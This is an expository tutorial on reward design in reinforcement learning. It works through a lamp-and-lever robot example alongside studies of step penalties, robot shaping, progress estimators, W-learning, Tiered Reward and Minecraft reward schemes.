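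The penalty can still go wrong if the episode can end another way. Suppose the lamp robot's task ends when it eats, and there is an open stairwell at the dark end. Falling in also ends the task, with no reward or penalty of its own. With a penalty of 1 per step, walking to the food is worth −3.38 and falling down the stairs is worth −1, so the best policy is to fall. A penalty of 0.1 avoids this, because the walk is then worth 2.80. The smaller penalty also guides the search equally well, because until the robot reaches the food, every estimate is ten times smaller and the robot makes the same choices.

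### High starting values

Koenig and Simmons's other recommendation is to keep the rewards the same and start every estimate high. This is called optimistic initialisation, because the initial estimates are higher than what the agent will actually get. When the agent tries an action, it gets less than estimated and lowers that action's estimate, so the actions it hasn't tried now have higher estimates.

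In the lamp robot's corridor, starting all 44 estimates at 10 with no step penalty is exactly equivalent to using a step penalty of 1. When the robot first presses at the dark end, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, the same as with the penalty, and the estimate falls from 10 to 9.5. Every estimate stays 10 higher than it would have been with the penalty, so the robot makes the same choices. Koenig proves a similar equivalence for tasks that end at the goal. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, starting all the other estimates at 1 gives the same order of search time as a step penalty.

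High starting values can't change which policy is best, so they don't send the robot down the stairs in the long run. But the designer needs to know roughly how large the true values are. A starting value of 10 is too high for the dark end, which is worth 5.08, and too low for the lit square, which is worth 14.57. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that the estimates can stay too high for a long time, because a state only looks bad once all its actions do. With a neural network, the estimates may also fall too early, since each update can lower them for states that the agent has never visited.

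Koenig's proofs for Q-learning cover only tasks without randomness. When outcomes depend on chance, a few unlucky results can push the estimate for a good action below its true value, so the agent still needs to act at random some of the time.

### Distant goals in large tasks

A limit of order |A||S|² is reassuring for 60 states, but many tasks have far more. A room with 30 switches has about a billion possible settings. If only one setting earns a reward and nothing distinguishes it in advance, any agent will have to try about half of them on average. A step penalty can stop the agent from returning to settings it has already tried, but it provides no information about which of the others to try first.

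Koenig and Simmons prove a more general version of this in *Exploration with and without a Map*. If an agent starts without knowing what its actions do, no method has a better order of worst-case search time over all possible layouts than Q-learning with a step penalty. In some layouts, an agent can do better by building a map and taking the shortest known route to something it hasn't tried. In one layout with 61 states, Q-learning can need about 13,500 steps, while an agent with a map needs at most about 1,500. The map saves the agent from retracing its steps, but it covers only the places the agent has already been.

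Researchers are still working on better ways to use what an agent learns before it finds a reward. One approach is the successor representation, which describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterwards. The agent can learn this without any rewards, and researchers have used it to guide exploration and to measure distances for shaping rewards. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations* (2025) tests an alternative that also takes rewards into account, and reports better performance than the successor representation in several settings. These results fall far short of showing that an agent can find any distant goal in a large task.

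The same difficulty affects language models that get a reward only for a correct final answer. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and GRPO samples its answers in groups of eight. Only about one group in 1,250 will contain a correct answer, and the model learns nothing from the others. A step penalty helps the robot, but a small penalty for each word wouldn't fix this problem. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one would get the highest reward, so the model would learn to give short wrong answers.

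## Paying for primitive behaviours first

Animal trainers reward partial versions of a behaviour before the animal can perform all of it. To teach a pigeon to peck a disc on the wall, a trainer first gives it grain for turning toward the disc, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching the disc with its beak. Skinner called this shaping, and the series of easier targets is known as successive approximation. A pigeon that got grain only for pecking the disc might never earn any, because it might never do so by chance.

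A trainer would reward the lamp robot for phototaxis first and, once it could find the lamp, for pressing the lever. This order seems justified, since an untrained robot needs an average of 264 steps to make its first lever press and spends 220 of them getting to the lamp for the first time.

### Robots that chase lights and flee noises

In *Robot shaping* (1994), Dorigo and Colombetti applied the trainers' method to small mobile robots, some real and some simulated. The tasks included following a light, running home at a noise, and finding a light behind an obstacle. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper by Urzelai, Floreano, Dorigo and Colombetti, calls the procedure remarkably similar to Skinner's. In both cases, the trainer starts with the subject's spontaneous behaviour and uses rewards and punishments to bring it gradually closer to the target.

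*Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's review of the book that came out of this work, explains how the robots learned. Each robot had a set of if-then rules, such as "if the light is on the left, turn left", and each rule had a strength. When several rules matched what the sensors detected, the strongest usually decided the action. A separate reinforcement program constantly sent the robot rewards and punishments. These changed the strength of the rules behind the latest action, and part of the change passed back to the rules that had triggered those rules. A genetic algorithm then made new rules from the strong ones. Punishments and rewards together worked better than rewards alone.

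One robot had to chase lights unless it heard a loud noise, in which case it had to run for shelter. It is possible to train this as a single behaviour, which Dorigo and Colombetti called holistic shaping. They recommended modular shaping instead, which works as follows:

1. Train one module to chase lights, with no information about noise or shelter.
2. Train a second module to run for shelter, with no information about lights.
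3. When both work well enough, freeze them by switching off their learning.
4. Train a coordinator to choose between them.

Each module has much less to learn than a single learner would. Suppose the light and the shelter can each be in any of eight directions, and the noise is either on or off. A single learner faces 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 situations. The chasing module faces only 8, the hiding module another 8, and the coordinator 2, since it just has to learn that hiding takes priority when there is a noise.

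Shalizi points out that the coordinator's rewards are often the hardest to design. Rewarding a robot for turning toward a light is fairly easy, but the designer also has to make sure that rewarding individual choices between modules produces the right behaviour overall.

The robots learned quickly, although they did better on the basic behaviours than on the combined ones, and better in simulation than in reality. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, reports that a real robot learned to approach a light under several conditions of noise and damage. Modular shaping suited robots with separate modules, but robots with a single controller learned better from holistic shaping. Dorigo and Colombetti concluded that results are best when the robot's design and the order of training both match the structure of the task.

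More recently, Wuoti (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning based positive phototaxis of mobile robot with minimal sensing*, used even simpler equipment, a Q-learning robot with one light sensor and only four states. The states recorded whether the robot was moving ahead or looking for a new heading, and whether the light had got brighter or dimmer. Its only reward was for light. In simulation and on a real floor, it learned to keep going when it was heading toward the light, and after it arrived it spent most of its time near the brightest point. This shows that a direct reward can teach phototaxis to a very simple agent. Staying near the brightest point was a success in this task, but the lamp robot would go hungry if it did the same.

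### Rewarding several goals, and progress toward them

Phototaxis is easy to reward because the robot can measure it at every step. Mataric (1996), in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, recommends looking for similar measures in harder tasks. Real-world robots have several goals, so she suggests rewarding each one separately and adding what she calls progress estimators, which reward or punish the robot depending on whether it is measurably getting closer to a particular goal.

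Her robots, in groups of up to four, had to find pucks and carry them home. She hard-wired some behaviours, such as grasping a puck and avoiding obstacles. The robots had to learn when to use four others: wandering, heading home, moving apart and resting. The right choice depended on whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was close, and whether it was "night" on its internal clock. This gave 16 conditions and, with four behaviours to choose from in each, a table of 64 entries.

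The robots earned rewards for picking up a puck, dropping it at home, and being at home at the end of the night. They were punished for dropping a puck elsewhere or waking up away from home. They also had two progress estimators. The first worked only while a robot carried a puck, rewarding it for getting closer to home and punishing it for moving away. The second worked only when a robot was near another, and rewarded it for increasing the distance between them. If a robot made no progress for long enough, it stopped its current behaviour and tried another.

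Mataric compared three training schemes, with twenty trials of 15 minutes for each.

| Rewards | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Only for bringing a puck home | Q-learning | At most a third |
| For several events | Running total of rewards | About 60% |
| For several events and for progress | Running total of rewards | At least two-thirds |

The first two schemes differ in their learning rule as well as their rewards, so the large gap between them isn't clear evidence for rewarding several goals. A running total adds up the rewards a behaviour has earned in each condition. Unlike Q-learning, it doesn't pass value back from later rewards, so a behaviour that earns nothing directly gets no credit. The second and third schemes use the same learning rule, so comparing them is a fairer test of the progress estimators. Differences in how quickly the robots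 learned each part of the task also support the use of estimators. The robots quickly learned what to do while carrying a puck, when they had constant feedback on their distance from home, but took longer to learn how to find pucks, for which there was no progress estimator.

Progress rewards can also make accidental successes less misleading. Suppose a robot carrying a puck happens to roll into the home area while dodging an obstacle. The reward for arriving makes dodging look like a good way to get home. If the robot also gets a reward for every move that brings it closer to home, the accident has much less influence on what it learns.

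Mataric also tried giving the different kinds of reward different weights, but the robots learned no faster and no more reliably. She attributed this to the subgoals being independent of one another. A robot carrying a puck home isn't losing a chance to earn the reward for finding one, so it matters little which of the two rewards is larger.

Balch's *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* made a cleaner comparison by using Q-learning with every reward scheme. Simulated robots, in teams of one to eight, had to collect red and blue objects and deliver them to matching bins. They chose among six behaviours based on nine yes-or-no features, such as whether a red object was visible. Some robots were rewarded only for their own deliveries, and others whenever any robot on the team made a delivery. A third group used a version of Mataric's rewards, which rewarded picking up an object and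 moving toward a bin with it, as well as delivering it. Balch also replaced Mataric's zero reward for an uneventful step with a negative one because this makes Q-learning converge faster, as the step penalty did in the corridor.

The robots with the extra rewards settled on a policy soonest. But after enough training, they delivered almost exactly as many objects as the robots rewarded only for their own deliveries, and both groups did as well as Balch's best hand-written program. The robots with the team reward did worse. Balch generally prefers to reward only deliveries, since this builds in fewer of the programmer's assumptions, and would add the other rewards when the robots have to learn quickly.

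### Does phototaxis deserve the higher reward?

These experiments give some support for rewarding primitive behaviours, but a designer might go further and reward phototaxis more than pressing the lever. There are three good arguments for this.

Rewarding primitive behaviours first makes sense because the robot can't practise later skills until it has them. In *Reinforcement-Driven Shaping of Sequence Learning*, Luciw makes the related point that waiting for random exploration to find the right order of behaviours becomes untenable as the number of behaviours grows. A primitive behaviour can also be useful for more than one task. In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997) trained a robot to do several distinct tasks by building on the same innate behaviour.

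To check how much a reward for phototaxis helps in the corridor, suppose the designer gives the robot 1 for every step toward the lamp and −1 for every step away, much like Mataric's reward for heading home. The robot learns as before, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all its estimates starting at zero. The first time it steps forward from a square, the estimate for that action rises to 0.5, so if it comes back to that square it will step forward again. If it steps back from a new square, it gets −1 plus the discounted value of the square behind, which comes to −0.55, so it won't step back from that square again before it finds the food.

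The robot now takes four steps on average to get past each square. It reaches the lamp after 40 steps instead of 220, and presses the lever after 44 instead of 264.

This big improvement doesn't depend on the size of the reward. With rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, the robot still presses the lever after 44 steps on average, for the same reason that a smaller step penalty guides the search equally well. Timing matters much more, because a reward that the robot gets only once it is under the lamp doesn't shorten the first 220 steps, however large it is. This is a reason to reward phototaxis early and at every step, but not to reward it more than pressing the lever.

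The second argument is that an early reward has to stand out from noise, and here size can matter. To tell which of two actions is better, the agent needs the difference between their average rewards to be about twice the standard error of that difference, which is a measure of how far it is likely to be off by chance. If the actions differ by d and each reward varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the agent has to try each action about this many times:

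n = 8σ² / d²

Say the robot's reward also includes penalties for bumps and energy use, which vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. If a step toward the lamp earns 1 more than a step away, the robot needs about 32 tries of each to tell them apart. If it earns 4 more, the robot needs only 2. A larger reward helps only when the noise comes from outside the phototaxis reward. If the light sensor is unreliable, multiplying its reward by four also multiplies its errors by four, and the robot still needs 32 tries. Much of the noise in Mataric's experiment was in the reward itself, because radio delays often gave the robots the wrong position and therefore the wrong reward for progress. They learned anyway because the rewards were frequent and mostly right.

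A much larger reward for a later skill can also drown out the reward for a primitive one, as in Dann and Thangarajah's game of Pong and Atlantis. But their PopArt agent still learned reliably at a ratio of ten to one, the same as the ratio between the food reward and a reward of 1 for walking. Noise therefore limits how small the primitive reward can be, but that limit can be well below the reward for the later skill.

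The third argument comes from biology. Many animals are born liking simple things such as sweetness and warmth. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) considers such primary rewards from an evolutionary perspective, in which a good reward leads to success across many environments. If evolution attaches rewards to simple stimuli, perhaps designers should too.

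A simpler explanation for this pattern, though, is that genes can specify a response to sugar much more easily than a response to a well-planned hunt. This explains which rewards are easy to build in, but not how large a reward for light should be compared with a reward for food. Innate responses can also change over an animal's life. Wuoti describes a study of honeybees in which nurse bees, which spend much of their time inside the hive, reacted less to light than foraging bees did.

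Moving toward light doesn't have to involve reward either. In a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple type of robot that Wuoti also discusses, wires run directly from the light sensors to the motors, so the robot turns toward the light without learning anything. A designer who already knows that the lamp robot will need phototaxis could hard-wire it, as Mataric did with grasping. Wuoti objects that fixed wiring can't adapt to a weak motor or a changing environment, which is a good reason to let the robot learn phototaxis if its hardware is unreliable.

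None of these arguments shows that phototaxis should always earn more, or even that it should earn something forever. Skinner's method itself involves withdrawing rewards, because the trainer stops giving grain for a turn once the pigeon has started to approach the disc. Urzelai and colleagues switch a module's learning on only when its performance falls below a threshold, such as 90% positive signals. (Withdrawing a reward from an agent that is still learning causes problems of its own, which a later section covers.)

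### When the relative amounts matter

Rewarding one behaviour more than another matters in some robot designs but not in others. If phototaxis and pressing have separate learners, each with its own reward, the robot never compares the two amounts. The designer could multiply every reward in the phototaxis module by 1,000, and the module would still learn to chase lights in the same way. The coordinator isn't affected either, because it has its own reward for choosing the right module.

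In some learners, even the size of a single reward makes no difference. The modules that Urzelai and colleagues trained use only the reward's sign, so rewards of 1 and 1,000 produce the same update. After a reward, the network becomes more likely to repeat the motor command it has just given, and after a punishment, more likely to give the opposite one.

A single Q-learner does compare the amounts, because it has to choose between staying under the lamp and pressing. With a bonus of 1 for light and a reward of 10 for food, as in the clipping example, its best policy is to press, but a large enough bonus would make staying under the lamp the better policy.

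In a design between these two, separate modules learn from their own rewards but compete for control. Humphrys analyses one such system, W-learning, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to his doctoral thesis. Each module suggests an action and makes a bid, called its W-value, and the robot carries out the suggestion with the highest bid. The bid is roughly how much value the module would lose if the robot followed another module's suggestion for one step.

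Humphrys proves that if the designer multiplies all of one module's rewards by a positive number c, the module's policy stays the same but its bids are multiplied by c. The change in bids can make the module gain or lose control of the robot.

This can happen in the corridor. Suppose one module gets 1 for each step that ends under the lamp, and the other gets 10 for food. Walking to the lamp is best for both, but once there, staying is better for the light module and pressing is better for the food module. For the light module, staying is worth 10. Pressing is worth only 3.49 because it sends the robot to the dark end, ten steps from the next reward, so the module bids 6.51. For the food module, pressing is worth 14.57 and waiting one step is worth 13.12, so it bids only 1.46.

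| Light reward | Food reward | Light module's bid | Food module's bid | What the robot does under the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.51 | 1.46 | Stays |
| 1 | 50 | 6.51 | 7.29 | Presses |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.30 | 1.46 | Presses |

With rewards of 1 and 10, a single learner should press the lever, but the robot with competing modules stays under the lamp. The food module bids too low because its bid includes only the reward lost by waiting one step, although it will lose every later bid too. The food reward has to be about 45 before its module wins. A ratio of rewards that works in one design can therefore fail in another on the same task.

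Adding the same constant to all of a module's rewards leaves its bids as they were.

Changing only one of a module's rewards is riskier. Humphrys considers a module with three levels of reward, for the best event, a good event and anything else. It can collect the good reward on each of the next four steps, or give those up and get the best reward on the fifth. With gamma at 0.9 and a good reward of 1, the first option is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. The second is worth 0.656 times the best reward. The module should therefore take the four good rewards if the best one is 5, and wait if it is 6. Once its choice changes, it may conflict with modules it used to agree with, and the designer can no longer predict the winner just by scaling the old bids.

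## Paying more for steps nearer the goal

A designer who rewards both phototaxis and pressing could increase the reward at each stage, so that the later skill always earns more than the primitive one. The agent then gets a larger reward for moving to the next stage and a smaller one for going back. The main support for this approach comes from Sowerby and colleagues, who compared equal and rising rewards on the 60-state chain described earlier.

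### How to tell whether a reward is easy to learn from

Many rewards lead to the same best policy, but an agent learns much faster from some than from others. Sowerby and colleagues showed this on a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava, and slips sideways one time in five. They generated about 10 million random rewards, and only 5,000 made the intended policy the best one. When they trained a Q-learning agent on each of those 5,000, the number of times its preferred action was the intended one varied widely.

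They use two measures to explain such differences. One is the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the second best. At the dark end of the lamp robot's corridor, stepping toward the lamp is worth 5.08 and staying put is worth 4.57, so the gap is 0.51. Five steps from the lamp, it is 0.86. The larger the gap, the further off the agent's estimates can be before it picks the wrong action.

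The other measure is the subjective discount, the smallest discount factor from which the reward makes the intended policy the best one at every value up to the agent's own. The earlier robot can earn 6 by a route of three steps or 10 by a route of six. The long route is better only if gamma is above 0.843, so for a designer who wants the long route, this reward has a subjective discount of 0.843. Raising the long route's reward to 20 lowers the subjective discount to 0.669. The agent still uses its own gamma of 0.9, but it no longer needs to look as far ahead to choose correctly. On the lava grid, rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning, although the match between subjective discount and learning speed wasn't perfect.

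### Letting a program choose the rewards

For a fixed policy, the value of an action is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each reward's weight is the expected number of times the agent will collect it, with later times discounted. We can therefore write the requirement that the intended action's value exceed every other action's by at least δ as a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under such inequalities, can find the rewards between −1 and 1 that make δ as large as possible.

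Sowerby and colleagues impose this requirement at two discount factors, the agent's own and a lower one, and repeat the calculation for different values of the lower one. They also keep δ at 0.01 or more. Otherwise, the program could reach a very low subjective discount by shrinking the action gap to almost nothing.

The original rewards on the lava grid were −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program set them to −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action was the intended one 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the old ones. Learning was fastest with an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest possible one.

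There is some evidence that the size of the action gap matters less than this suggests. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, used a 50-state chain to test a learner that shares its estimates between neighbouring states. The learner failed at low discount factors, and its performance hardly changed when they multiplied all the rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger. They attribute the failure to differences in the gap from state to state, rather than to small gaps, the usual explanation. A method that evened out the gaps by learning values on a logarithmic scale did much better at low discount factors.

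On the earlier chain, the step penalty gave an action gap about 20 times larger than the goal reward did. Each value under the penalty is 20 times the value under the goal reward, minus 20. Multiplying the values doesn't help a learner that uses a table, so most of the penalty's advantage probably comes from subtracting 20. This makes the starting estimates of zero optimistic, which improves exploration.

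### Nineteen subgoals on a chain

To test rewards along the way, Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state of the 60-state chain, for a total of 19. The agent got −1 for every ordinary state and 1 for the goal, with a discount factor of 0.95. In one design, it got −0.7 for every subgoal, slightly better than for an ordinary state. In another, the researchers used the linear program to set the subgoal rewards, which rose toward the goal.

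| Rewards | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| −1 per step, nothing for the goal | 0.9249 |
| −1 per step, 1 for the goal | 0.9238 |
| The same, with −0.7 at every subgoal | 0.9510 |
| The same, with rising subgoal rewards | 0.8232 |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.2128 |

The agent learned significantly faster from the rising rewards than from the equal ones. It also learned faster with no subgoal rewards (the second row) than with equal ones, so poorly chosen subgoal rewards can be worse than none.

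The subgoal reward cannot be much higher than −0.7, because the agent can collect it as often as it likes. By stepping back and forth between a subgoal and the state next to it, the agent gets the reward every second step, while walking toward the goal it gets the reward only every third step. With a subgoal reward of −0.6, going back and forth at the first subgoal forever would be worth −16.10 and walking to the goal only −16.44, so the agent would do better never to reach the goal. At −0.7, walking to the goal is worth slightly more than going back and forth, −17.03 compared with −17.08. A single step in the right direction is then worth only about 0.004 more than a step back. That is below the threshold of 0.01, which explains why the subjective discount in the table is slightly higher than the agent's own discount factor.

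Rising rewards reduce this problem because the next subgoal carries a larger reward than the one the agent has just reached. Sowerby and colleagues compare this to an annual pay rise.

When the program could set a separate reward for every state, it produced a jagged pattern that fitted as many increases as possible between −1 and 1. All the rewards before the goal were negative, so that none would be more attractive than the goal. But rewarding every state isn't enough alone, because another state-by-state reward, with an action gap near zero, did much worse.

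These results come from a single simple chain. The linear program also requires the intended policy and the effect of every action as inputs, and a designer who knows both could usually program the agent directly.

### Subgoals that pay only once

Equal rewards work much better if the agent can collect each one only once. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, studied tasks with one-time rewards, such as those for picking up a key or eating a pellet in Pac-Man. They proved that if there is only one sequence of subgoals, the number of rounds of updates needed to find the goal depends on the longest distance between consecutive subgoals rather than the whole distance to the goal. In their example, this reduced the rounds from eight to three, and the agent still took the shortest path.

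They also trained Q-learning agents on a small Pac-Man game, with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing.

| Other rewards | Wins after 500 episodes | Wins after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 57.8% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 12.9% |

The pellet rewards greatly sped up learning. With the survival reward, which it could collect at every step, the agent learned to dodge the ghost instead of finishing the game.

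In a maze with locked doors, the agent got a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened, and 10 for reaching the exit. After 40 episodes, 90 out of 100 agents found the exit, compared with 3 out of 100 without the extra rewards. But in a maze with several routes, the agents settled on a 24-step route with more doors, although there was a 12-step route. When the exit reward was 1,000, they took the short route. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an exit reward of 10, arriving 12 steps sooner is worth only about 2.25 more, which didn't make up for the lost key and door rewards. With an exit reward of 1,000, it is worth about 225 more. Three deep-learning algorithms showed the same pattern.

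Rewards for subgoals don't have to increase toward the goal if the agent can't repeat the subgoals, but the reward for the goal still has to be large enough. Giving each reward only once also requires the agent's state to include what it has already collected. Otherwise, the same square will give a reward on one visit and not on the next.

### Tiered Reward

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman later worked with Sundara Raman on a rule that doesn't require a linear program. Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, have the designer sort the states into tiers from worst to best. All the states in a tier pay the same, and the rewards must satisfy this condition:

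r₁ < r₂ / (1 − γ) < r₃ / (1 − γ)² < … < rₖ / (1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

Here r₁ is the reward for the worst tier and rₖ is the reward for the goal. As before, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The condition therefore requires one step in a lower tier to be worse than staying in the next tier forever.

A simple way to satisfy it is to start with 0 for the goal and find each lower reward by dividing the one above it by 1 − γ and subtracting a small constant. With a constant of 1 and gamma at 0.9, four tiers pay −111, −11, −1 and 0. In a version of the corridor where the task ends when the robot eats, they could look like this:

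| Tier | Where the robot is | Reward per step | Value of staying there forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 10 steps from the lamp | −111 | −1,110 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 steps from the lamp | −11 | −110 |
| 3 | Under the lamp | −1 | −10 |
| 4 | Fed | 0 | 0 |

A single step from the second tier back into the first earns −111, which is worse than the total of −110 for staying in the second tier forever. Under the lamp, a single step back earns −11, while staying forever totals −10. The robot always does better by staying in its tier than by falling back, and better still by moving up. From the dark end, walking to the lamp and pressing is worth about −412, compared with −1,110 for staying in the dark. Because all the rewards are negative, they also encourage exploration, as a step penalty does.

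However, reaching the goal has to end the task. In the original corridor, pressing the lever sends the robot back to the dark end, and it has to walk through the two lowest tiers again. Waiting under the lamp forever adds up to a penalty of only 10, so with these rewards the robot would never press the lever.

### What the tiers guarantee

When outcomes depend on chance, it isn't always clear which of two policies is better. One might reach the goal 5% more often but also end up in lava 8% more often. Zhou and colleagues leave such cases undecided. In their definition, one policy dominates another only if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit lava, and at some point it does better on at least one of the two. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it.

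With three tiers (lava, ordinary states and the goal), a looser condition is enough to guarantee that the best policy for the reward is Pareto-optimal:

lava reward < ordinary reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

Suppose lava gives a reward of −11, ordinary states −1 and the goal 0, with gamma at 0.9. The total discounted reward for reaching the goal is −1 after one step, −1.9 after two and −6.51 after ten. For hitting lava, it is −10.9 after one step, −10.81 after two and −10.35 after ten. Delay therefore lowers the total for a run that ends at the goal and raises it for one that ends in lava. A policy that dominated the agent's would reach the goal sooner or more often, or hit lava later or less often, so it would get more reward. No such policy can exist, because the agent's policy is by definition the one that gets the most.

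Three rewards in the right order can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose lava gives −1, ordinary states −0.9 and the goal 0. Wandering forever is then worth −9 and entering the lava only −1, so the agent has a reason to jump in. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 random sets of rewards in the right order for the lava grid and found that 90.5% of them led to a dominated policy.

For more than three tiers, they prove that no other policy can reach all the better tiers at least as early and as often while also doing no worse at avoiding the bottom tier. When each of two policies is better in some way, though, the agent's preference still depends on the exact rewards.

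### Experiments with tiers

In one test, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, and 20% of its moves were random. The number of flags it had collected determined its tier. A Q-learning agent learned faster with tiers than with a step penalty and a goal reward. It also did better than an agent that got the same tiers as potentials, a form of reward covered in a later section. On four other small tasks, including a 90-state chain, agents first reached the goal sooner when there were more tiers.

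Zhou and colleagues also used an algorithm called PPO to train neural networks to act from images in three small grid worlds: an empty room, four connected rooms, and a world with a locked door and a key. With three tiers, the networks learned fastest in all three worlds, although the results in the four rooms varied a lot between runs. Increasing the tiers to seven or nine helped with the locked door. In the four rooms, five tiers worked best, and each further increase slowed learning.

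The likely reason is the range of the rewards, which grows exponentially with the number of tiers. With gamma at 0.99, each tier's penalty must be more than 100 times that of the next better tier. If the constant is 5, five tiers run from 0 down to about −5 million, and nine tiers run down to about −505 trillion. Networks need rewards in a small range, so Zhou and colleagues rescaled them to lie between −1 and 0. With nine tiers, the second-best tier would then be about 10⁻¹⁴ below the goal, too small a difference for a network to learn.

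They lowered gamma to 0.5 to limit this, but that may not fully explain what happened in the four rooms. At 0.5, the second-best of nine tiers is still 0.004 below the goal, a small but detectable difference.

### Rising rewards in larger tasks

Designers of larger tasks often use rising rewards without such strict conditions. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to build agents that find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. An agent earned 1 for its first log, 16 for stone, 64 for iron ore, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond, and could earn each reward only once per episode. The diamond was worth more than the other eleven items combined, which totalled 547, because the organisers wanted to favour agents that came close to a diamond over agents that reliably collected the early items. In the track with fewer restrictions,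 the winner found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, but it used its own more elaborate reward system.

*DreamerV3*, an agent for many kinds of task, instead received a reward of 1 for each of the twelve items in the same sequence, whatever the item's value. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) explains that this was to make the total easy to interpret. Neither project compared the two schemes directly, so they don't show which is better for learning. *EviCraft* (2026) scores Minecraft agents on 22 milestones worth 10 to 300 points, with more for later phases, but only to evaluate them. Because the point values are a design choice, it also reports how many runs reach each milestone.

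Rewarding every item can also mislead an agent. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) gives an example from Minecraft. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves behind the crafting table the agent needs to make its next tool, a stone pickaxe. A higher reward for the stone pickaxe could make it worthwhile to take the table along, but only after the agent has made one and learned its value.

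In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) used rising rewards to train simulated robot arms to move objects, open cabinet doors and turn taps. The designer provides a simple test for each stage, such as whether the robot has grasped the handle. The reward is the stage number plus or minus up to a third, an adjustment set by a network that learns to tell runs that got past the stage from runs that didn't. A state in stage 2 therefore earns between 1.67 and 2.33, and any state in stage 3 earns more. Across more than 1,000 variants of the tasks, robots learned better from these rewards than from a reward for success alone, and in some tasks they did about as well as with rewards experts had written by hand. For the cabinet door, the experts' reward took over 100 lines of code, while the new method needed only two yes-or-no tests.

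### Finding the subgoals and their order

All these schemes depend on someone knowing which states matter and in what order. Agents are still poor at working this out for themselves. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, used a game in which agents must block laser beams for one another to reach the exits, but get no reward for crossing a beam. Two algorithms designed to find subgoals did no better than an ordinary one. Both solved the task easily once crossings earned a reward.

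In another version, Molinghen and Lenaerts delayed the reward for each crossing by up to four steps. The agents' policies got worse as the delay grew, even though the number of rewards stayed the same. This supports rewarding subgoals promptly, but it doesn't test whether later subgoals should earn larger rewards.

More recent methods try to get the order of the subgoals from a source other than the designer. *STO-RL* (2026) uses a language model to order the subgoals, then converts that order into potentials. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) works from recorded runs. It compares each state with the one a fixed number of steps later, and adds a reward if the later state appears to be enough of an improvement. It judges improvement using a separate set of value estimates, which it trains beforehand and never updates with the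 added rewards. If the added rewards changed these estimates, a state could look like progress only because the method had already rewarded it.

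## Paying less for what has been mastered

Rewards that rise toward the goal usually stay fixed throughout training. A designer can also lower the reward for a behaviour once the agent is good at it, as a pigeon trainer does when he stops giving grain for turning once the bird has started to approach the disc. Two arguments for this are that it frees the learning rule to work on something new and that it frees the agent's time. Only the second holds up well for a simple learning agent.

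### Cutting the light bonus

When a reward stays constant, prediction errors disappear on their own, as they did for the fully trained robot pressing the lever. Suppose the lamp robot gets a light bonus of 2 for each step that ends under the lamp, and 10 for food as before. Staying under the lamp forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Once the robot has learned this, another step there is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so the prediction error is zero and the robot learns nothing more from the bonus.

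Lowering the bonus therefore can't do much to reduce the corrections the learning rule makes. It adds corrections, because the robot's estimates are still based on the old bonus. The argument is a little stronger for a neural network with noisy rewards, where the errors never quite disappear and each update can disturb estimates for other states.

But the bonus takes up the robot's time. Pressing the lever once, walking back and then staying under the lamp is worth 16.97 (10 for the food plus 6.97 for returning to the light). Staying without pressing is worth 20, so a fully trained robot never presses.

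Now the designer cuts the bonus to zero. To keep the example small, suppose the robot can only stay or press when it is under the lamp, and its learning rate is 0.1. The first update after the cut is:

new value of staying = 20 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20) = 19.8

Each update lowers the value of staying by 1%. The value falls slowly because the robot still expects the next step to lead to a valuable state, so the error is only a tenth of the value, and the learning rate reduces the change to a tenth of that error. Staying is worth 17.03 after 16 updates and 16.86 after 17, so the robot then presses the lever.

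A robot with all four actions takes longer because it also has to unlearn other ways of collecting the bonus. For example, stepping off the lit square and straight back was worth 18. The estimate of 16.97 for pressing is also out of date, since it includes future bonuses. As that estimate falls toward 14.57, the robot will sometimes wait under the lamp again until the estimate for staying has fallen further.

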